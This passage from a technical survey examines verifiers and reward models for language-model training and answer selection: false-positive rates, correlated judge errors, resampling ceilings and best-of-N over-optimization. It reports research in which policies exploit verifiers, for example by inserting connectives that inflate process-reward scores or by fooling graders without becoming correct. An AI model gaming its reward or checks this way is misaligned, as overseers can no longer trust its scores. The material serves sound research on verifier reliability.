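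Verifiers that only return a score can also be fooled when they have no reference answer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight such reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one written to exploit the model. On average, each model scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On one type of attack, hedge stripping, one model did so in only 21.4% of pairs. The largest model, with 20 billion weights, did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack.

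*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared Math-Verify with 13 model-based verifiers on 168 cases and trained models with both types of verifier. It found that a strong model-based verifier mattered much more when the answers were difficult to check.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect

Without a reference answer, a verifier has to find the error in the solution itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how a verifier's success at this depends on the model that wrote the solution. They used 15 models as both generators and verifiers, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 problems in other fields. Each verifier saw a problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict.

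The measure that changed most was the true-negative rate, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one error, so the gap did not arise because the generators failed on different problems. These rates correspond to false-positive rates of 32% and 83%. An acceptance can therefore multiply the odds that a solution is correct by at most 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B, which makes it very weak evidence in the second case.

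Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of errors that strong models make. Weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution reads well. An analysis of the solutions supported this explanation, since visible mistakes became less frequent as the generators improved. Faulty reference answers may also contribute to the drop. A strong model makes fewer real errors, so correct solutions that the answer key marks wrong would make up a larger share of its recorded failures.

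The fall from 68% to 17% is between two finished models, not between two points in one policy's training, although training is meant to move a policy in the same direction. Both figures are for one verifier, but the same pattern appeared with nearly all the verifiers and in all three fields.

Problem difficulty mainly affected the other error, rejecting correct solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems their own answer is often wrong, and comparing against it is like grading with a faulty answer key. Verification improved steadily with the verifier's capability on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy (the average of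 the true-positive and true-negative rates) levelled off at around 0.65.

### Nine judges with two independent votes

If one judge is unreliable, a developer might ask several and take the majority verdict. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the errors of nine frontier models overlapped on 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean no linear association and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

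*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is 2.18. Under this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise *n* above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. No voting rule can recover the right verdict on these items, because no judge gave it. About half of these shared errors came from the judges choosing the label "contradiction" where it did not apply. Some of the 51 items may be mislabeled, which would make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are. The correlation may also differ for other tasks, such as checking mathematical solutions.

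Correlated errors also matter for research on verifiers, because many studies use agreement between models as a substitute for the truth. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, for example, the second model's approval adds less assurance than an independent judge's would, so their manual check is important.

### When a process reward model rewards style

A process reward model scores every step, so a plausible but empty solution should be less likely to get a high score. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on models from Skywork and Qwen by editing existing solutions, searching for text that raises the score, and training a policy on the scores.

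Rewording a solution or making it wordier, without changing its meaning, moved most scores by less than 0.1, so style seemed to have little effect. The scores responded less reliably to changes in content. Pairing a solution with an unrelated problem typically lowered the score from Skywork's model by about 0.8 but barely changed the score from Qwen's. Inserting false assumptions into the reasoning sharply lowered the Qwen model's scores for some solutions but left many others unchanged.

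The search for text that raises scores worked best against the smallest model. Adding 100 tokens, many of them connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", to flawed solutions raised the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.24 to 0.95. The average from Skywork's larger model rose only from 0.29 to a peak of 0.35, and the score from Qwen's model fell.

In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy on AIME problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while the share of correct answers stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute 43% of the increase in reward to style, which Gupta and Joshi describe as the part that disappeared when the trained policy's responses were rephrased. The other 57% can hardly reflect correct solutions either, because so few answers were right. The policy wrote elaborate but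 faulty reasoning when trained with Skywork's reward model, whereas with Qwen's it wrote so little that it made no errors the model could detect.

The policy had only 1.5 billion weights and could solve very few of these problems, so it had little chance of earning the reward through correct solutions. A stronger policy might have behaved better. Still, the experiment shows how limited the editing test was. Rephrasing hardly affected the scores of ordinary solutions, but it removed a large part of the reward from solutions written by a policy trained on the verifier's scores. Qwen's model also held up against the search for score-raising text, but a policy still exploited it.

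### Wrong verdicts and badly chosen criteria

Grading with a rubric can fail in two ways. Suppose a user describes chest pain and the response does not recommend urgent medical care. If the rubric has a criterion for that recommendation, the judge may wrongly mark it as met. If the rubric has no such criterion, the judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give the dangerous response a high score. A better judge would correct the first failure, but the second requires a better rubric.

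Gupta and Joshi found that, compared with a panel of frontier models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones on medical rubrics. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. In another study, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges on difficult, disputed criteria ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%. As for the criteria, policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 35.9 for those trained on reference-based rubrics.

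One of the training studies they describe separates the two failures. With a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But when other judges compared the responses without seeing the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had become better at meeting the criteria and, in those judges' view, worse at answering. Those judges were also language models, so the figure depends on their own preferences, but it suggests that accurate verdicts on the criteria were not enough to ensure better answers. Scale Labs describes a related problem, in which the training judge's scores rise while quality falls, and its researchers propose a remedy called rubric dropout.

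### Verifiers for computer-use agents

Computer-use agents are models that operate software through its on-screen interface, for example to process emails or fill in a spreadsheet. A verifier for such an agent has to judge a long series of actions and their effects, and the agent's final message may contain a false report of success.

Many benchmarks avoid model-based judges. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Grades the Graders?*, a Scale AI study of verifier design, that OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam use programmatic checks. The tasks now include drafting financial memos and drawing 3D diagrams, and verifiers supply both the evaluation and the training signal for such work. A script can easily confirm that a cell contains the right total, but judging whether a memo is sound takes a rubric or a human reader. A script that checks only for the expected headings could pass a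 bad memo, just as a unit test with too few inputs can pass faulty code.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the Universal Verifier, a model-based system they built for web tasks. They report a false-positive rate near zero, compared with at least 45% for the verifier from WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge, two earlier systems. They attribute much of the improvement to the rubrics, whose criteria must be specific and not overlap. If two criteria cover the same action, a single mistake counts twice. The system agrees with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agree with each other.

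These figures come from the developers themselves. Browserbase, which builds tools for browser agents and took part in the work, also presents the verifier as a source of training signals. A low false-positive rate on existing runs is encouraging for that purpose, but Gupta and Joshi found only audits of agent verifiers and no studies of how the verifiers' errors affect training.

Other projects change what the verifier reads or learns from. The judge in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* reads written accounts of what each agent did, which are easier to compare than full recordings but useful only if they include the decisive step. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* addresses judges' bias towards fluent model behaviour. Its verifier learns from pairs of actions at the same point in a task, one from a trusted demonstration and one from the agent. These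 pairs provide labels without a reference answer, but if the agent finds an equally good way to do the task, the label may count against it.

### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

A test set measures a verifier on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs the verifier has to judge. Suppose a verifier accepts 10 of 1,000 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 1%, and accepts all ten because they contain the same phrase. If the policy learns to put that phrase in every wrong answer, the false-positive rate on its outputs rises to 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. The phrase had little effect on the test result because few answers contained it, but training makes it more common because it earns a reward. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the test answers came from models that were trying to solve the problems, so a lone brace would rarely, if ever, have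 appeared among them.

A judge's accuracy still gives some indication of how training will turn out. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, using a language model to predict whether each program would pass its tests. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge led to a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from running the real tests, while a 4-billion-parameter judge led to 0.704. Each judge was used in only one run, and the two differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as the number, so the gap can't be attributed to accuracy alone.

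Among more accurate verifiers, ranking on a test set poorly predicts which one will train the better policy. xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but according to Gupta and Joshi it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study they cite, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a standard benchmark than specialised reward models, yet it trained better policies.

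Developers can learn more by regrading the policy's own outputs throughout training, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This check depends on the second judge not sharing the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to produce responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure their progress.

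## Sampling until the verifier accepts

*Resampling* is a simple way to use a verifier at answer time. The system draws outputs one at a time, returns the first one the verifier accepts, and gives up after a set number of tries. If the verifier accepts only correct outputs, more tries can only help. But if it sometimes accepts wrong ones, more tries make the system more likely to return an answer to a given problem without making that answer more likely to be correct.

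### The success formula and its ceiling

Suppose that a policy answers a certain problem correctly with probability *p* on each try. With probability TPR·*p*, the answer is correct and the verifier accepts it. With probability FPR·(1 − *p*), the answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway. Otherwise the verifier rejects the answer and the system tries again. The probability *a* that a try ends in acceptance is therefore

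*a* = TPR·*p* + FPR·(1 − *p*)

The system reaches its third try only if the verifier has rejected the first two answers, which has probability (1 − *a*)². The probability of returning a correct answer on exactly the third try is then TPR·*p*·(1 − *a*)². Adding up the corresponding terms for tries 1 to *N* gives

probability of success = (TPR·*p* / *a*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*)

The first factor is precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it does not depend on *N*. The second is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer within *N* tries, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Their product therefore cannot exceed the precision, however many tries are allowed. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds for a system that draws all *N* answers at once and returns a random one of those accepted.

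The table shows the outcomes for a hard problem with *p* = 0.02 and a verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10.

| Limit on tries | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.8% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 59.9% | 29.1% |
| 50 | 15.5% | 84.3% | 0.2% |
| None | 15.5% | 84.5% | 0% |

*Coverage*, the probability that at least one of *N* sampled answers is correct, would be 64% for 50 answers. But the system stops at the first answer the verifier accepts, and the verifier usually accepts a wrong answer before the policy produces a correct one.

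False negatives matter much less if the FPR is zero, because every answer the system returns is then correct and false negatives only increase the number of draws. The average number of draws needed for an acceptance is 1/*a*, which on this problem is 50 for a perfect verifier, 56 with a TPR of 0.90, and 111 with a TPR of 0.45. If the FPR is 0.10, however, halving the TPR to 0.45 also lowers the ceiling from 15.5% to 8.4%, because each rejected correct answer leads to another draw, which may be a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

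Even without false positives, resampling never succeeds if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure in 2024 whether this happens in practice. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that come close. One required a function name missing from the task description, so a model could sample correct patches indefinitely without guessing the name.

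The ceiling can also be written in terms of Youden's J. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive how far resampling falls short of the best possible policy. If nothing limits how far that policy may depart from the original one, their result is equivalent to

ceiling = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)·J / *a*

Resampling therefore beats a single unchecked answer in the long run only if J is positive, but J alone does not determine the size of the gain. A verifier with a TPR of 0.81 and an FPR of 0.01 has the same J as the one in the table, 0.80, but its ceiling on this problem is 62% instead of 15.5%. On hard problems, lowering the FPR helps far more than raising the TPR by the same amount.

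### Weaker models and incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured such ceilings on programming tasks, using models that are now old, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families. They used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and the extended test suite to judge whether programs were actually correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the share that also passed the extended tests shows how accurate the model would be if it could resample without limit.

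One task asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also truncated each number to an integer, turning 2.5 into 2. The original tests used only integers, so they accepted it.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited sampling, some models could not have matched the accuracy of a single program from GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but these were common. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

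The measured gap depends on how accurate the extended tests are. Stroebl and colleagues argue that catching any faults these tests miss would only widen the gap, but if the tests reject acceptable programs, the gap looks larger than it is. They removed the clearest cases of such rejection from a second benchmark, MBPP, by excluding 28 tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

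Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found that the false positive rate of the HumanEval tests rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This looks like the opposite pattern, and Iyengar presents the reanalysis as a replication, but the two studies use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong (1 minus precision), whereas Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong programs that the tests accept.

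A stronger model's errors can be harder to detect, as Zhou and colleagues found with model-based verifiers, while its accepted programs are still more reliable. Suppose a weak model is right on 10% of its tries and has an FPR of 1.5%, while a strong model is right on 90% and has an FPR of 31%. If the tests accept every correct program, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer errors.

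### Why the best number of tries can be small

On a single problem, every try has the same expected value, so if the first is worth making, the hundredth is too. In practice, some problems are easy and others are hard, and the difficulty of a given problem is usually unknown. That can make it best to stop after a few tries, even ignoring the computation used.

Suppose half the problems are easy, with *p* = 0.5, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.01. The verifier again has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and returning nothing scores 0. On an easy problem, a try returns a correct answer with probability 0.45 and a wrong one with probability 0.05, so its average score is 0.40. On a hard problem, the probabilities are 0.009 and 0.099, and the average score is −0.09.

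| Limit on tries | Expected reward, easy problem | Expected reward, hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.090 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.600 | −0.170 | 0.215 |
| 3 | 0.700 | −0.242 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.750 | −0.306 | 0.222 |
| None | 0.800 | −0.833 | −0.017 |

The best limit is three tries. By then, 12.5% of the easy problems and 71% of the hard ones still have no accepted answer, so 85% of the problems that reach a fourth try are hard. About a quarter of acceptances on the first try are wrong, compared with 55% on the fourth. The verifier and the policy have not changed, but most of the remaining problems are hard ones, where an acceptance is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

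Stroebl and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on their recorded programs. They shuffled each model's 200 programs per task 1,000 times, stopped each sequence at the first program that passed, and assumed that a wrong program does 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The best number of tries was often below 10. When the harm was 4 times the good, it was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

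As the number of tries increased, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families. The best number of tries was much higher for those families, especially when the penalty for a wrong program was small, and the researchers found no explanation for the difference between models. If there is no penalty, more tries never reduce the reward. The penalties are assumptions, since the study did not measure how much harm a wrong program does in any real application.

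### Making the verifier stricter

The calculations so far treat the TPR and FPR as fixed, but many verifiers return a score, and the developer sets the minimum score for acceptance. Raising this threshold lowers both rates, so the system needs more draws to find an answer that passes, but precision rises if higher scores are better evidence of correctness.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. A very lenient threshold corresponds to the top right corner, where both rates are 1, and a very strict one to the bottom left, where both are near 0. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of resampling on a given problem depends only on *p* and this curve. A developer with a small budget has to use a lenient threshold, so the top right part of the curve determines accuracy. With a large budget, the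 threshold can be very strict, and the ceiling on accuracy depends on how steeply the curve rises from the bottom left corner.

For example, if several verifiers each have a TPR of 0.90 at the threshold where the FPR is 0.10, they all have a ceiling of 15.5% at that threshold on a problem with *p* = 0.02. Their ceilings can differ greatly at higher thresholds.

| What happens as the threshold rises | Ceiling with the strictest threshold |
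|---|---|
| TPR and FPR fall together, so TPR stays at 9 times FPR | 15.5% |
| TPR approaches 100 times FPR | 67% |
| FPR reaches 0 while TPR is still 0.30 | 100% |

In the last case, 30% of the correct answers score higher than any wrong answer. The system needs 167 draws on average to find one of these, but it never returns a wrong answer.

A developer therefore cannot learn from small trials which verifier will do best with a large budget. Dorner and colleagues prove that any accuracy observed up to some budget is consistent with verifiers whose accuracy approaches 100% with more draws, and with others whose accuracy approaches zero. Accuracy can approach zero only if the verifier gives its highest scores to wrong answers. Even if precision always rises with the score, accuracy could either stay where it is or climb to 100%.

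The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama models to write and verify solutions. The verifier reasoned about each solution and rated it from 0 to 10, usually five times, and the ratings were averaged to give a score. For a few questions, the researchers collected 1,000 solutions each, estimated the ROC curve and used it to predict the accuracy of resampling. The predictions closely matched simulations. On the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as verifiers when the system drew few solutions, and differed only when it drew more.

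These experiments were only moderately strict. Even when the threshold was a perfect rating, the highest possible, resampling often stopped after a few draws. Once some wrong answers receive a perfect rating, raising the threshold cannot exclude them. As *N* grows, systems that return the highest-scoring of *N* answers approach the same limit.

Dorner and colleagues also connect the ceiling to reinforcement learning, which often includes a penalty for departing from the original policy. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, then as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the same distribution of answers as resampling from the original policy until the verifier accepts. The ceiling may therefore limit training as well. The proof concerns the ideal solution for one problem at a time, which real training runs rarely reach.

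### Sampling, mixing models or verifying more

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can draw more answers from one model, add answers from a second model, or collect more verdicts from the verifier. Iyengar compares these options using other researchers' published outputs and verdicts, many of which came from older models such as Llama 3.

Sampling more answers from the same model helps less than its average accuracy suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers MATH problems correctly on an average of 27% of its tries. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

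A second model can help if it solves problems the first cannot, but models often fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. A calculation that assumed independent failures predicted a gain of 5 percentage points from mixing the two, but the actual gain was 1.6.

When judges share mistakes, a majority vote can even lower precision, which happens if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for correct ones. Iyengar tested this with votes drawn from eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, replacing one verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges,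 so voting mostly confirmed the shared mistakes. Success rates changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the success rate with 64 samples rose by 4.8 points.

Because the best division of the budget varies so much, Iyengar proposes estimating it from data. The method, called SPLIT, draws typically 8 to 64 outputs for each of a small set of problems with known answers. It uses these to estimate how difficulty varies, how often the models fail together and what errors the verifier makes. It then applies an extended version of the success formula to every possible division and chooses the best. On new problems, versions of SPLIT suited to each dataset came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5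 points in some setting.

Some of these margins exaggerate SPLIT's advantage. On MATH with a simulated verifier, the rule of using the strongest model scored about 12 points lower than SPLIT, largely because the smallest budgets were too small for a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the rule then returned nothing. A developer would be unlikely to follow the rule at those budgets. With real tests on programming-contest problems, SPLIT's advantage over the same rule was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. SPLIT also needs labelled problems that resemble the ones in use, and a new measurement whenever the policy changes.

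### When to return nothing

If a system reaches its limit before the verifier accepts an answer, it can return nothing (*abstain*) or return one of the rejected answers. Mukherjee and colleagues allow the second option in one version of their procedure. Returning a rejected answer is reasonable if a wrong answer is no worse than none, as in most benchmarks. But for the hard problem with *p* = 0.02 and a limit of ten tries, it would raise the share of correct answers by less than 0.1 percentage points and the share of wrong ones from 60% to 89%.

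How a study scores abstention therefore affects how useful a strict verifier appears. Iyengar counts it as a failure, as do Dorner and colleagues, whereas Stroebl and colleagues give it a reward of zero and penalize wrong answers. Under Iyengar's scoring, strictness is harmful when there are few tries. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent's patches were correct 32.5% of the time. With one patch per task, accepting only patches that a language-model verifier rated at 0.5 or higher reduced the success rate to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and the agent had no second try. Using no verifier was best with one patch, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter threshold with four or more. If wrong patches had been penalized, the strict threshold might have been worthwhile even with one patch.

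Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses *C* points, and no answer scores 0. Returning an accepted answer then raises the expected score only if its precision exceeds *C* / (1 + *C*), which is 50% when *C* is 1 and 80% when *C* is 4. In the example with two kinds of problem, accepted answers are correct 90% of the time on easy problems and 8% on hard ones. A system that could tell them apart would answer only the easy ones and average 0.40 points per problem, compared with 0.229 for the best fixed limit on tries. Such a limit is a rough substitute for knowing which problems are hard, because a problem is more likely to be hard after several rejections in a row.

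Stopping at the first acceptance also saves computation. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, systems that did this used 5% to 25% less of their budget for about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on problems that still had no accepted answer, and choosing the model for each new try, raised success by 0.56 points on average.

### Resampling with a near-perfect checker

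Many of the discouraging results come from verifiers with a substantial FPR. If the FPR in the example with two kinds of problem falls from 0.10 to 0.001, accepted answers to hard problems are correct 90% of the time. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, every further try is then worthwhile, rather than only the first three, and the average reward approaches 0.90. A finite limit is best only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about nine times the reward for a correct one.

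Weak models also become more competitive. If a verifier has no false positives and accepts at least some correct answers, a weak model can reach 100% on any problem that it sometimes solves, so with enough tries it can beat a single answer from a stronger model. It is then limited by its coverage, the share of problems that it solves at least once. Iyengar examined 175 systems and found 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of them had resolved, although the tests for some of those tasks may reject correct patches.

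Even with a low FPR, the ceiling on accuracy is low when problems are hard enough. With an FPR of 0.001 and a TPR of 0.90, the ceiling is 95% when the policy's success rate *p* is 0.02, but only 8% when *p* is 0.0001. On the harder problem, the system would stop after about 900 draws on average. Drawing many samples is most useful on problems that the policy rarely solves, but on those problems even a very small FPR can exceed the policy's success rate.

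The distribution of errors across problems also matters. With an average FPR of 0.001, the verifier could accept one wrong answer in 1,000 on every problem, which gives the ceiling of 95% at *p* = 0.02. Or one problem in 1,000 could have a check that accepts everything, while the other 999 have no false positives. Resampling would then fail on that problem and have a ceiling of 100% on the rest. Proof checkers are closer to the second case, because a mistranslated statement affects every attempt at that problem and none at the others. The contest tests that Iyengar studied are also uneven, with an FPR of zero on most problems and a high one on a few.

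Tests with few tries rarely reveal a small false positive rate (FPR). Iyengar proves that over *N* tries, false positives can lower the success rate by at most *N* times the average FPR. With an FPR of 0.001 and ten tries, the loss is at most 1 percentage point, so the verifier looks almost perfect. With the same FPR and thousands of tries on very hard problems, false positives can make up most of the answers the system returns.

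## Ranking answers and guiding generation with a verifier's scores

A system that stops at the first accepted answer uses only a yes or no from the verifier. If the verifier returns a score, the system can generate several answers and compare them, or score unfinished answers to decide which to continue. Scores carry more information than yes-or-no verdicts, but a system that picks the highest-scoring of many answers tends to pick ones that the verifier overrates.

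### Three ways to choose among five solutions

Suppose a model writes five solutions to a problem. Three end in answer A, and a verifier gives them scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The other two end in answer B and score 0.95 and 0.30.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (highest single score) | 0.60 | 0.95 | B |
| Majority vote (number of solutions) | 3 | 2 | A |
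| Score-weighted vote (sum of scores) | 1.65 | 1.25 | A |

Best-of-N fails when the verifier gives even one wrong solution a very high score. If A is correct, the score of 0.95 makes best-of-N select a wrong answer. If B is correct, best-of-N selects it, although both votes do not. Scoring a correct solution too low does little harm as long as another correct solution scores well.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, does not use the verifier's scores, so the verifier's errors cannot affect it. It fails when the policy's most common answer is wrong. It also needs an answer checker to decide which solutions agree. If the correct answer is 1/2, a checker that treats 0.5 as a different answer splits the correct votes. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* that both voting rules became much less accurate as this checker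 became less reliable.

In a score-weighted vote, isolated scoring errors matter less because each one changes only a small part of an answer's total score. The vote fails when the verifier overrates most of the solutions that share a wrong answer. With many solutions, the correct answer wins if its share of the solutions times its average score exceeds the same product for every wrong answer. If 30% of the solutions are correct and 40% share one wrong answer, the verifier has to score the correct solutions more than a third higher, on average, than those that share the wrong answer. If the verifier gives every solution about the same score, the weighted vote becomes a majority vote.

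Voting can also exceed the ceiling on resampling, which was 15.5% for the hard problem in the previous section (*p* = 0.02, TPR 0.90, FPR 0.10). Suppose the system counts the accepted solutions for each answer. Accepted correct solutions make up 1.8% of all solutions (90% of 2%), and the verifier accepts a tenth of the solutions that give each wrong answer. With enough samples, the correct answer therefore gets the most votes if every wrong answer makes up less than 18% of the solutions. This assumes that the verifier accepts every wrong answer at the same rate, and it may take thousands of samples. Voting also requires answers that the system can group, so it does not help with essays, or with programs that nobody has grouped by behavior.

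### Why the highest score is often too high

Picking the solution with the highest score favours solutions that the verifier overrates as well as good ones. Suppose 100 solutions are equally good, and the verifier's scores differ from their true quality by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 scores will overstate the solution's quality by about 0.25 on average, and the highest of 1,000 by about 0.32.

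With errors of this kind, a larger *N* does no harm, because the solutions are equally good. *Over-optimization*, a fall in the true quality of the chosen answer as *N* grows, occurs only if the most overrated solutions are worse than the ones they displace. For example, suppose 50% of a policy's solutions are correct and score 0.80, 49.5% are wrong and score 0.40, and 0.5% are wrong but contain something that earns a score of 0.99.

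| *N* | Best-of-N returns a correct solution | Average score of the returned solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.60 |
| 7 | 95.8% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 60.6% | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.99 |

Accuracy peaks at seven solutions and then falls, while the score keeps rising. A developer who monitors only the score would see steady improvement. A weighted vote would be safe here, because the overrated solutions are too rare to add much to any answer's total.

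Researchers measure how hard a method selects by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy. This is the average, over the outputs that the method returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the method makes each output. For best-of-N, the standard formula is

KL divergence ≤ ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

To derive the formula, let *v* be the share of the policy's outputs that a given output outscores. For a single random output, *v* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *N*, its probability density is *N·v*^(*N*−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. The bound is 1.4 for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. The actual divergence can be much smaller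 if the policy has few distinct outputs. If it has only two, equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this measure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an early study of the problem. They had a "gold" reward model stand in for true quality and optimized against a less accurate proxy. As the divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-N both to improve the gold score and to over-optimize, but the relationship between the proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. Larger policies gained less from optimization and peaked at a similar divergence to smaller ones. The study predates today's reasoning models, and its gold standard was itself a model.

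Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data used to train the proxy as a variable in their formula. With a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, both for best-of-N and for a method that reweights the policy's outputs by score. More data makes the proxy more accurate, so it affects how much true reward can be gained at a given divergence.

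### Limiting the influence of a high score

In best-of-N, a larger *N* makes it more likely that the samples include a good answer, but it also gives the highest scores more influence. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate these two effects. They measure the verifier by ε, the square root of its average squared error on the policy's own outputs for a given prompt. They also compare the method with a better policy, and measure how far that policy departs from the original one:

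*C* = average of (probability under the better policy / probability under the original policy)

The average is over the better policy's outputs. They call *C* a coverage coefficient, although it differs from coverage in the sense of drawing at least one correct answer. If the better policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the original policy, *C* equals 1/*p*, where *p* is the original policy's success rate, so *C* is 50 when *p* is 0.02.

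With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most about

*C*·ln(1/ε)/*N* + ε·√*N*

The first term shrinks as the system draws more samples. The second grows because best-of-N can make any output up to *N* times as likely as it is in a single sample. The average squared error can therefore be up to *N* times as large on returned outputs as on ordinary ones, and the average error can be up to √*N* times ε. In the example above, the overrated solutions contribute little to ε because they make up only 0.5% of outputs, but best-of-1,000 nearly always returns one.

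The best choice of *N* balances the two terms and gives a shortfall of about (*C*ε²)^(1/3). Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less than about √(*C*ε²). If *C* is 50 and ε is 0.01, these are 0.17 and 0.07 before the omitted factors. Their own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower figure up to a constant factor. It works in three steps:

1. Draw *N* outputs and score them.
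2. Give each output a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the average weight is 1.
3. Draw new outputs and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, until one passes.

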